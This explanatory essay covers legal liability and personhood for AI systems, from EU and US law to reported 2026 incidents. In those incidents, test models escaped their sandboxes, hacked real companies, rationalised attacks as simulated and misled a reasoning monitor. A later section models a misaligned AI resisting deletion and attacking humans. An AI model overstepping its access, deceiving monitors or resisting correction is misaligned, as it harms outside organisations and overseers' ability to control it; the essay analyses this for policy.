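In 2017 the European Parliament considered compensation funds as one way to pay people harmed by robots. It also suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become legal persons, so that the robot would owe the compensation. The suggestion met strong opposition, and several American states have since passed laws forbidding legal personhood for AI.

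### Electronic persons

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is a resolution, so it called for new law but did not create any. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study several options. One was to require makers or owners of robots to buy insurance, as car owners do. Another was a fund that would pay for damage when a robot was uninsured, and contributors might get limited liability in return. A public register might link each robot to its fund. The last option, for "the long run", was to give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

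The Parliament warned in its resolution that when a robot makes its own decisions, the traditional liability rules might not identify anyone who has to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a shop's delivery robot learns to save time by cutting across a cycle path, and a cyclist crashes into it. The maker may not have foreseen this behaviour, and the shop may never have noticed it. If the robot were an electronic person, the cyclist could claim against it, and its insurance or fund would pay.

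This reasoning depends on the robot's agency, not its feelings. The resolution even listed "absence of life in the biological sense" among the characteristics of a smart robot.

The Parliament probably overstated the gap in liability law. Its resolution accepted that makers, owners and users could be strictly liable, even for an accident nobody had foreseen. It also claimed that the 1985 product liability directive covered only manufacturing defects, but the directive defined a defect by the safety people are entitled to expect, so it covered dangerous designs as well.

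The Parliament said that for the time being a human, rather than the robot, had to be responsible, and that a trainer's responsibility should grow with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training.

### The open letter and the expert group

In April 2018 more than 150 European experts in robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against electronic personality. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly under the influence of science fiction. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. If robots had the status of human beings, they would acquire human rights such as dignity. The company and the trust were unsuitable models because people direct a company and a trust needs a human trustee.

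The objection about human rights applies only to a legal status modelled on that of human beings, which the Parliament had not asked for. The point about companies is more serious, because even if legislators required every electronic person to have a human representative, they would still have to decide whether the representative, or anyone else, must pay when the robot's money runs out.

The Commission had meanwhile set up an expert group on liability and new technologies, which reported in 2019. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* that the group concluded autonomous systems do not need legal personality, because the harm they cause can and should be attributed to existing people or organisations. Where current law fails to do this, Fernández Llorca and colleagues prefer placing new duties on people to creating a new category of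 legal person. For example, a statute could make the shop strictly liable for its delivery robot and require the shop to carry insurance. The cyclist would then be paid without anyone suing the robot. Without such a statute, though, the cyclist might receive nothing if nobody had been careless and the robot had no defect.

### From operator liability to the withdrawn directive

The Parliament changed its position in October 2020, when it asked the Commission for a regulation on the liability of "operators". Its draft stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. An operator could be the user who controls a system and benefits from it, or a company that continuously supplies the system's data and essential technical support.

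Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable and would have needed insurance. The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. Operators of other systems would have been liable unless they could prove they were not at fault. Neither group could have escaped liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously.

The Commission chose a weaker rule when it proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Its main device was a "presumption of causality" (McDonald, 2023, *AI Systems and Liability*). If a claimant showed that someone had broken a relevant duty and that a causal link with the AI system's performance was reasonably likely, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the harm. This would have helped the cyclist if the shop had ignored a duty to monitor its robot, but not if it had done everything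 the law required.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. The EU therefore has strict liability for defective products, including software, but leaves most claims against the users of AI systems to national law.

### American states that forbid AI personality

American legislators took up the question from the other side. Their measures use the word "personhood" for legal personality.

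| Measure | Stage | Main provisions on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | Law | Denies personhood to AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota, 2023 | Law | Excludes AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects from the definition of a person |
| Utah, H.B. 249, 2024 | Law | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood for AI, animals, plants, land, bodies of water and other things |
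| Ohio, H.B. 469 | Bill introduced in September 2025 | Would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them personhood, and bar them from marrying or serving as company officers |
| Kentucky | Proposal of September 2026 | Would confirm that AI is not a person and cannot be a shield from criminal liability |

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) counts at least four states that had explicitly prohibited legal personality for AI by 2026. The lists of excluded entities in the earlier laws suggest that legislators were thinking about rivers and animals as much as software. Activists in several countries have won legal personality for rivers, but Alexander and colleagues point out that the legal person in these cases is an organisation of people with duties towards the river.

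Idaho and Utah deny legal personality to dogs, which can suffer, as well as to rocks and land, so their laws do not depend on sentience. Ohio's bill does refer to sentience, but a legislature cannot settle by declaration whether a system has experiences, and the bill could make people responsible for harm without addressing that question.

These prohibitions do little for an injured person, because no American court had treated AI systems as legal persons before they passed. The Kentucky proposal, sponsored by Democratic state representative Adrielle Camuel, might do more (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). But preventing a company from avoiding liability by blaming its AI system would not always be enough to convict it. Some offences require knowledge that nobody at the company may have had, as in the Law Commission's example of the misled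 investors.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies when someone sues a person or company that developed, modified or used an AI system alleged to have caused harm. The defendant may not argue, as a defence, that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not address legal personality for AI.

Air Canada had tried a similar argument before a tribunal in British Columbia. Its chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could apply for a discount after travelling. The airline suggested that it was not responsible for what its chatbot said, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. AB 316 rules out the argument in California, where defendants might otherwise have tried it with more sophisticated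 systems.

AB 316 bars one defense but does not create strict liability. Suppose a landlord in Sacramento lets an AI agent manage the heating in an apartment building. The agent turns it off during a cold week, and an elderly tenant becomes ill. The landlord cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but she may still argue that something else caused the illness, that nobody could have foreseen the agent's mistake, or that its developer was at fault.

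AB 316 would also leave developers free to blame their users. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describe OpenAI's response to the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide. The company argued, among other things, that the boy had got around ChatGPT's safeguards. The law would not exclude this argument, because it concerns the boy's conduct rather than the machine's autonomy.

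Stanger and Schneier see a pattern of companies claiming the benefits of a chatbot's speech while avoiding responsibility for it. Elon Musk's xAI told a federal court in Colorado that every choice in building its chatbot Grok was an act of expression. When Grok praised Hitler in 2025, the company attributed the posts to a code update independent of the model, and an apology appeared under Grok's name. Under AB 316, a California court would disregard any suggestion that Grok alone was to blame. The code update explanation would not help xAI much either, because somebody at the company presumably made the update.

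### Delaware's AI companies

A state can forbid AI personality and still allow an AI system to run a company, because the company is the legal person. Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, is considering a new type of business with an AI agent as its legally recognised manager. According to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026), such a company could sign contracts, own property and be sued, within a state-supervised test scheme.

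Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on 19 November that the proposal was still a draft and that nobody had introduced it in the state legislature. It would exempt many of the records that companies give their regulators from freedom of information requests. This would make it harder for outsiders to learn from the tests, which are the main justification for the scheme. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) describes a letter of 26 October in which James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents.

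The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026) that an AI system in charge of a company would acquire the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections. Strictly, the rights would still belong to the company, and the AI system would only exercise them, but this may make little practical difference if no human can overrule the system. Ohio's bill would prevent this by barring AI systems from company management.

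### The comparison with companies

Supporters of legal personality for AI often point out that companies already have it. McDonald gives the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987 and killed nearly 200 people. Prosecutors charged its operator, P&O, with manslaughter, but the case failed because they could not identify a senior individual whose guilt would count as the company's. Parliament later created an offence of corporate manslaughter that depends on how managers run the organisation as a whole.

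McDonald thinks that people injured by AI systems face a similar search. Many firms may have supplied the data, trained the model, adapted it and put it to use, and perhaps none did anything wrong. If the AI system were a legal person, the injured person could sue it directly. Its makers and users would have to give it a minimum amount of money or buy insurance for it.

McDonald compares this to a committee that hires someone by voting separately on three requirements. A majority may decide that the candidate meets each one, so the committee concludes that the candidate meets all three even though no single member thinks so. An AI system's decisions can similarly differ from anything its makers decided, so she thinks it can have legal duties of its own, though people would have to act for it.

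Legal personality doesn't require consciousness, since companies are legal persons without being conscious. McDonald makes this point in reply to critics who sometimes object that AI systems lack consciousness. Her case, like the Parliament's, therefore relies on agency and convenience, not sentience.

The ferry case supports McDonald's conclusion less well. P&O was already a legal person with money and managers, but prosecutors lacked a rule that connected the disaster to the company. A rule that a company answers for its AI systems would make a similar connection without creating another legal person. McDonald also criticises the 2022 directive as strict liability, although her description shows that it required proof of fault. Under true strict liability, the cyclist would not need to work out which of several firms had been careless. The shop could pay first and then claim a share from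 the others.

### One business and 100 AI entities

Joanna Bryson, with the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, argued in 2017 that legislators could make robots legal persons but should not, because people could use such robots as shields against liability. If a robot without money violated someone's rights, the victim could also be left with no effective way to get compensation. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) argues that the closest comparison to robot rights is corporate rights, and similarly warns that robot rights would protect companies from accountability.

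A simple example shows how the shield works. Suppose that an owner has €10 million and runs 100 delivery drones flown by AI. Each drone has one chance in a hundred each year of causing an accident that costs someone €1 million. The expected harm is

100 × 0.01 × €1 million = €1 million a year.

If one company owns all 100 drones and holds the €10 million, it can pay for ten €1 million accidents in a year, which will almost always be enough. Suppose the owner instead creates 100 AI entities, each a legal person with one drone and €100,000. When a drone causes a €1 million accident, its entity pays €100,000 and goes bankrupt. If limited liability protects the owner and the other 99 entities, the injured person cannot claim the remaining €900,000.

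| | One company | 100 AI entities |
|---|---|---|
| Total money in the business | €10 million | €10 million |
| Expected harm each year | €1 million | €1 million |
| Payment after a single accident | €1 million | €100,000 |
| Expected payments each year | About €1 million | €100,000 |
| Expected loss left with injured people each year | Almost nothing | €900,000 |

The split also affects safety, whether or not the drones feel anything. If better maintenance costs €300,000 a year and halves the number of accidents, it saves the single company about €500,000 in compensation. It saves the 100 entities only €50,000, so an owner interested only in profit would not pay for it.

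Human owners have used ordinary companies to limit their personal liability. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York court considered a taxi business divided among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance on them. The court held that this arrangement alone did not make the man behind the companies personally liable to an injured pedestrian.

AI could make such arrangements much cheaper. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank notes that owners could create AI entities at almost no cost (paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). A minimum capital requirement for each entity may then fail. In the drone example, a minimum of €100,000 would change nothing, because every entity already has that much. A minimum of €1 million would protect people injured in separate accidents, but requiring the owner to insure each drone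 for €1 million would also protect them, without making any drone a legal person. Zucca would instead combine the liability of all entities under common control, which would make the full €10 million available again.

This remedy does not work if all the drones fail together. Suppose that they run on the same model and that, once in a hundred years on average, a fault makes all 100 cause accidents. The expected harm is still €1 million a year, but it comes as a single loss of €100 million. The owner can lose only €10 million, whether one company or 100 entities hold it, so the expected payment is

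0.01 × €10 million = €100,000 a year.

Zucca therefore wants developers to be liable for harm caused by defects in their models, and to hold capital to pay for it. He compares a developer to a lender that bundles its loans and sells them to investors. Financial rules require such a lender to keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. He calculates that a developer would have to bear nearly all of the loss that the firms using its model could not pay, or the full harm if nobody could observe how much safety work it did.

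He also warns against copying insurance regulation, which often requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive 99.5 per cent of years. That standard would not cover a shared fault expected once in 250 years, so a developer that spent money to prevent one might need no less capital than before and gain almost nothing.

Zucca does not reject AI personality altogether, since he thinks these changes could make limited liability compatible with proper care. But under these changes, people and companies would pay for most of the harm. If legislators adopted them, an injured person would seem to gain little from being able to sue the AI system as well.

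### Where consciousness enters

Alexander and colleagues defend a different kind of legal personality, one that human beings have because of what they are and that companies lack. They think the law should keep treating current AI systems as objects, but that some future systems might deserve the same kind of recognition as humans.

They are concerned with whether the law would remain coherent, and their argument does not assume that these systems would be sentient. If robots became very like people, some owners might want to marry them, free them or leave them money, and courts would struggle to fit these wishes into property law. They expect company-type personality to be only a temporary solution. They accept that strict liability, insurance and licensing may be enough to deal with unpredictable AI, so their case for recognition does not depend on a lack of people to pay compensation.

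Hoel and Aguirre rely on consciousness when they discuss human-type personality, which they argue requires a single, lasting subject with good and bad experiences. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that a model running as a swarm of copies would lack the right kind of consciousness anyway. They object to company-type personality for a separate reason. They fear that AI systems would use a few rights to argue for more, until humans lost control. To keep AI from becoming a liability shield, they would register AI systems, keep them under human control and require their decisions to be readable in court. These safeguards would make sense even if Hoel and Aguirre were wrong about consciousness.

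Whether a government could permanently delete a dangerous AI system depends partly on the kind of legal personality the system has. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, note that a state can dissolve a company it has created but cannot revoke a human being's personality. They identify sentience and the capacity for self-governance as the usual criteria for the human kind. Sentience could therefore make it harder to justify deleting an AI system. Some writers, such as Salib and Goldstein (2026) in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, support AI rights for another reason, hoping to reduce conflict between AI systems and people. But neither sentience nor rights would give an AI system money to compensate a cyclist it injured, so someone would still need to insure it.

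## AI models that broke into real systems during tests in 2026

In 2026 four AI developers reported that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems, which nobody at the companies had intended. OpenAI made the first report on 21 July. Its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that the models took about 17,000 actions in under two days.

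Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It described three intrusions by its Claude models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, and added a fourth on 9 September.

### What the Claude models did

All four intrusions happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. The security firm Irregular built the exercises. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, because the purpose was to measure what they could do.

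| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Disabled its practice target by accident, tried to give up but found that the command did not work, then entered an outside system and read one person's private information | It used up its computing allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted an account | It lost access |
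| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious program in a public software repository, then used login details from one of the 15 outside systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | The session ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Lost its practice target when the machine shut down, then broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised that the company was real and stopped |

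Meta's model Muse Spark also exploited a security weakness at another company during testing. A Meta spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May during tests run by Irregular (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). The models reportedly took no information.

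### Why Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned

In July Anthropic thought these were mainly operational failures, believing that the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models were also misaligned, meaning that they behaved in ways their developer did not want. It found that they showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

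The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model noted that publishing its program on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it had reached was simulated, and later took the security scanners that installed the program for scripted actors. When Anthropic's researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly said so at only about 1 per cent of its steps. It could therefore recognise the evidence, but rarely did so while absorbed in the task.

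The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility more often but kept attacking at about the same rate. When the researchers told it outright that it had reached a live system, it stopped trying to publish the program by that route, but in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

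Opus 4.7, by contrast, realised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had agreed to take part. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct prohibition reduced it to zero. The internal research model stopped without prompting, but it did so in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point.

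Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had hidden its actions or pursued a goal of its own. A company's investigation of its own products deserves some caution, especially because AI systems did much of the grading. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents separately, with access to Anthropic's records and staff.

### Who would pay the security company?

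Suppose the security company in the Mythos 5 incident spent $200,000 (an invented figure) investigating the intrusion and securing its systems. Anthropic was both the maker and the user of the model, because it trained the model and ran it in the test. Irregular supplied the test environment.

Under negligence, the security company would have to show that Anthropic or Irregular had failed to take reasonable care. Neither knew about the open connection, but Anthropic has listed precautions that could have revealed it, such as checking every route to the internet and monitoring the tests. Opus 4.6 had broken into a system months earlier, in January, and a careful reading of the record of that intrusion might have exposed the problem. It was also foreseeable that a model told to hack would attack somebody if it reached the internet. The security company would have a reasonable case, although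 American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence. Anthropic and Irregular could each blame the other, and Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that defendants in such cases could bring claims against one another.

Later victims should find it easier to prove that the harm was foreseeable. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes the law professor Ryan Calo as saying that this "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

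If the rule for tigers applied, Anthropic would owe the $200,000 even if it had checked every connection. Irregular's mistake would not excuse Anthropic, just as a zoo would still have to pay if a contractor left the tiger's gate open. The security company might have to prove negligence, because it routinely installs unfamiliar programs to find out whether they are malicious and so somewhat resembles a vet who takes in a dangerous dog. But it had agreed only to examine a program, not to let anyone into its database.

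No court has applied this rule to an AI model. After the OpenAI breach, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) called for something close to it, since "ultrahazardous" is an older term for abnormally dangerous activities. Calo doubts that courts would agree under current law if they regard AI as socially useful (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

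The security company would probably recover nothing under product liability law. Strict product liability applies to products that a manufacturer has put on the market, and Anthropic runs these tests before it releases a model. The European Directive also does not cover commercial losses like this one.

A product claim would be more plausible if a customer had been using a released model when it broke into someone's system. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether a safer design was feasible, and Anthropic's account contains evidence on this. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on deliberately impossible tasks, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the other, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now considers leaving out this training a mistake. The two versions had scored similarly on safety tests at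 the time, so a court might still find the choice reasonable.

A rule that made only users liable would apply to Anthropic only because it ran the test itself. In Google's case, a court might treat Irregular as the user, and Google would then not be liable for the behaviour of its own model. The rule would also be unfair to ordinary customers. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. Any liability would fall on him, although the agent's developer was much better placed to prevent the hack.

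| Rule | Who would pay the security company? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anthropic, Irregular or both, if they were careless | Proving what reasonable care required |
| A keeper's strict liability | Anthropic | No court has applied the rule to AI models |
| Product law | Probably nobody | The model was not yet on the market, and the loss was commercial |
| A rule on users alone | Anthropic, as the company running the test | The maker would escape if someone else had run it |

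### Legal action so far

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he does not plan to sue OpenAI, though he wants lawmakers to consider how the law should deal with such attacks. Anthropic said in July that it was working with two of the affected organisations "to remediate" and was still trying to reach another, but it did not mention paying them.

American officials have concentrated on OpenAI. In August 2026 a group of state attorneys general asked the company to preserve its records of the Hugging Face intrusion and said it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. According to CPO Magazine, a bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI company to shut down operations after an incident that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage, or if an AI system resisted human attempts to stop it. The harm reported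 from the test intrusions is far below the thresholds for deaths and damage.

### Crimes that require intent

Gabriel Weil points out, in an article that eNCA quotes, that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face. The employee's break-in would also be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation.

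In the Claude cases, no person intended to access the victims' systems. Opus 4.7 knew, in the behavioural sense, that it was attacking a real company. But nobody can prosecute a model, and the law professor Matthew Tokson told the news agency AFP that courts are probably not ready to find criminal intent in anything non-human.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that prosecutors could rely on recklessness instead. One part of the Act covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage. They argue it might be reckless to run a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Their best precedent is a 1991 decision upholding the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread through university,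 government and military computers without further direction from him. However, Morris released his program so that it would spread, whereas Anthropic thought its models could not reach the internet.

An appeals court decision of 5 August does little to settle the matter, because the AI agents in that case were working for human users. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the Act against Perplexity, whose agents had entered Amazon customers' accounts.

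British law may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that could cause real harm should be an offence. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already contains a comparable offence of sending a car onto the road with nobody able to control it. Such an offence depends on what the person did and had reason to know, so a court would not have to decide what the car or the model intended.

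### Compensation and prevention

A court would have to know who ran the test, what the program did and how much the damage cost before awarding the security company its $200,000. It could treat Mythos 5 much like a boiler that burst. Anat Lior told Axios that courts don't always need to look inside an AI system to assign liability. For example, if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone.

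Properly sealing test environments is an equally simple way to prevent some incidents, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four of its own. But an agent that books travel or orders supplies has to use the internet. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. To prevent harm when a model has internet access, its developer has to know how the model weighs evidence and what it does when it cannot complete its task.

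In Anthropic's experiments, a reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. A single warning at the start of a test lasting many hours is therefore weak protection. The internal research model did much better after researchers told it that it could end an impossible task without penalty. It then always gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

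Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled an Anthropic monitoring system meant to flag reckless behaviour. The system flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the system flagged about 50 per cent. Boiler inspectors don't need this precaution, because boilers don't produce reasoning that could mislead them.

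None of these findings depends on whether Claude feels anything. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something, but they could still change the evidence the model was given and count how often it attacked. The model's agency matters much more, because the useful precautions depend on how it pursues a goal.

Someone who thinks rules should bind only people can accept all of this. A keeper who knows that frightened horses bolt can build a better fence without the horse having any duty to stay behind it. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that animals can act but cannot break the law. Anthropic's findings could likewise be the basis for duties on developers, such as testing models on impossible tasks, giving them a working way to stop, and checking their actions separately from their reasoning.

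The training of Mythos 5 supports this reply, because people at Anthropic chose which version to use. In a later experiment, a version with more of the training that Anthropic had left out scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning (lower is better), compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. A legal duty could have affected Anthropic's choice only if it applied to the developer, not the model.

Developers can't yet eliminate this behaviour through training. In simulated exercises that Anthropic based on the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so in 31 and 33 per cent. The simulations may exaggerate these rates, since an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and models that concluded their surroundings were fake were right. Even so, a developer that trains its model as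 well as anyone knows how also needs to limit what the model can access.

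## Proposals to give AI systems duties or rights of their own

Requiring developers to test their models, or to limit what the models can access, places no legal duties on the AI systems themselves. Some scholars think these requirements will not be enough once AI agents can do most of the work a skilled person does at a computer, and want the law to impose duties on the agents as well. Others would give AI systems rights, either to make conflict with humans less likely or because some future systems might deserve them.

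### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should give AI agents duties about as broad as those of humans, and should require developers to design agents that comply. Such an agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break the law for them. The most important duties would come from criminal law, constitutional law and the basic law of civil wrongs. They leave open whether an agent could sometimes do something that might turn out to be illegal.

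Proponents of law-following AI fear an "AI henchman", an agent that obeys the law only when this serves its user. Suppose an agent could win its company a contract worth $1 million by reading a rival's email, with a 5 per cent chance of a $5 million fine. A henchman would read the email because the expected fine, 0.05 × $5 million = $250,000, is less than the value of the contract. A law-following agent would refuse even if nobody could find out.

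AI henchmen, agents that will break the law for their superiors, would be most dangerous in government, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. A human official may refuse an order to search homes without a warrant, but a henchman would carry it out if the risk to its superiors was small. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore argues that before giving an agent any power, governments should verify that it will obey the law even when told not to.

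O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate each law into computer code, as earlier writers often assumed they would, because AI models can read statutes and court decisions, and future agents could consult a lawyer in hard cases. They would impose duties on agents because agents can understand a law, reason about it and try to comply. This reason does not depend on sentience, so an AI agent could have duties even if it felt nothing, while a dog, which can suffer but cannot understand a statute, would have none.

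### Duties for something that nobody can punish

Courts have long heard cases that name an object as the defendant, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). Alexander and colleagues explain that these cases let a court decide who may possess an object when its owner is absent or unknown, without making the object responsible for anything.

O'Keefe and colleagues want to make each AI agent a "legal actor", which has real duties but need not have any rights and is not a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, compares this status with one in Spanish law. Under Spanish tax law, for example, an inheritance that no heir has yet accepted can be a taxpayer, although it is not a legal person and human beings still have to file the tax return.

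A fine or a prison sentence would mean nothing to an agent that has no money and no liberty. Its duties would instead set a standard for its design, and people would pay if it fell short, much as a company answers for its self-driving car's infractions under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several means of enforcement:

- fines or damages for people who develop, possess or use henchmen
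- in government and other high-stakes work, a requirement to show that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it
- technical barriers that stop henchmen from running on large computer systems.

Even if people bear all the penalties, giving agents duties of their own would close the gap in employer-style liability, which depends on a wrong by the agent itself. If agents had a duty not to break into computers, a court could find that an agent had breached it and make the user or developer pay. Legislators could instead order developers to build agents that don't hack, or close the gap by holding the user or developer to the standard for a human employee. Because the user or developer would pay for the agent's breach, the proposal is compatible with rules on people and in practice depends on them.

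A more serious difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to train an agent to obey the law reliably. A law-following agent might decide that a law did not apply to it, just as Claude Mythos 5 set aside its own objection to a real attack by deciding that the internet was simulated. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents will not follow the law by default, and present their proposal as a complement to liability for users and developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions of the proposal among more than forty scholars, without trying to state a consensus.

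### The game between humans and a misaligned AI

Salib and Goldstein focus on AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, pursue goals their makers did not intend, and can anticipate how people will respond. They define these systems by what they can do, so the systems need not be conscious.

Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals will usually want to delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would support the company. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist, since it cannot achieve its goals if it is deleted. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game in which each side can either ignore the other or attack, meaning try to disable the other permanently. The table gives their illustrative payoffs.

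| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

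Threatening to punish the AI would make little difference, because it already expects humans to delete it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. With the payoffs above, such a right could produce peace if the AI obeyed humans and received 1,500 while humans received 3,500. But suppose attacking a peaceful opponent was worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI would need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, which would leave humans with less than 2,999. Humans could get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone, so the arrangement would not last. They might also break their promise later, since every protection they gave the AI would leave them worse off in some way.

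### Why contracts might keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in return for computing time. At present, the system's owner could take the computing time away.

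In the model, each honest exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained

1,667 × 3 = 5,001,

which is more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack. Each side therefore does better by continuing to trade, provided that it expects the other to do the same.

This calculation gives a distant benefit the same weight as an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein suggest that giving later benefits less weight would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but this is not always true. Suppose that each exchange counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before it. Even an endless series of exchanges would then be worth only

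3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000,

and attacking would still be better. For trade to win with these payoffs, the reduction would have to be less than 0.06 per cent per exchange, or the exchanges would have to become more valuable over time. Salib and Goldstein do expect trade to create growing wealth, so their conclusion may survive, but it depends on how patient an AI system is.

Contracts also don't rule out war, because a side that expects an attack still gets a payoff of 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and recommend granting the rights before AI systems become dangerous, to show that people intend to trade.

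### Objections to the right to trade

Salib and Goldstein argue from comparative advantage that even a very capable AI system could gain by hiring human workers. Suppose an AI system can do research worth $1,000 an hour and repair a server in 15 minutes. The repair would cost it $250 of research, so it would do better to pay a human technician $40, even if she takes all afternoon. The argument fails if the system has practically unlimited computing power, or if it is short of something that people need to survive, such as energy.

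Another objection is that an AI system could use its earnings to become powerful enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the cost of fighting with a war that destroys 20 per cent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect half of the remaining 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, so both would prefer a peaceful deal that gave them more than that. But if the AI had a 90 per cent chance of winning and the war destroyed only 5 per cent, it could expect

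0.9 × 95 per cent = 85.5 per cent

of all resources by fighting. Humans could then keep at most 14.5 per cent in any deal the AI would accept.

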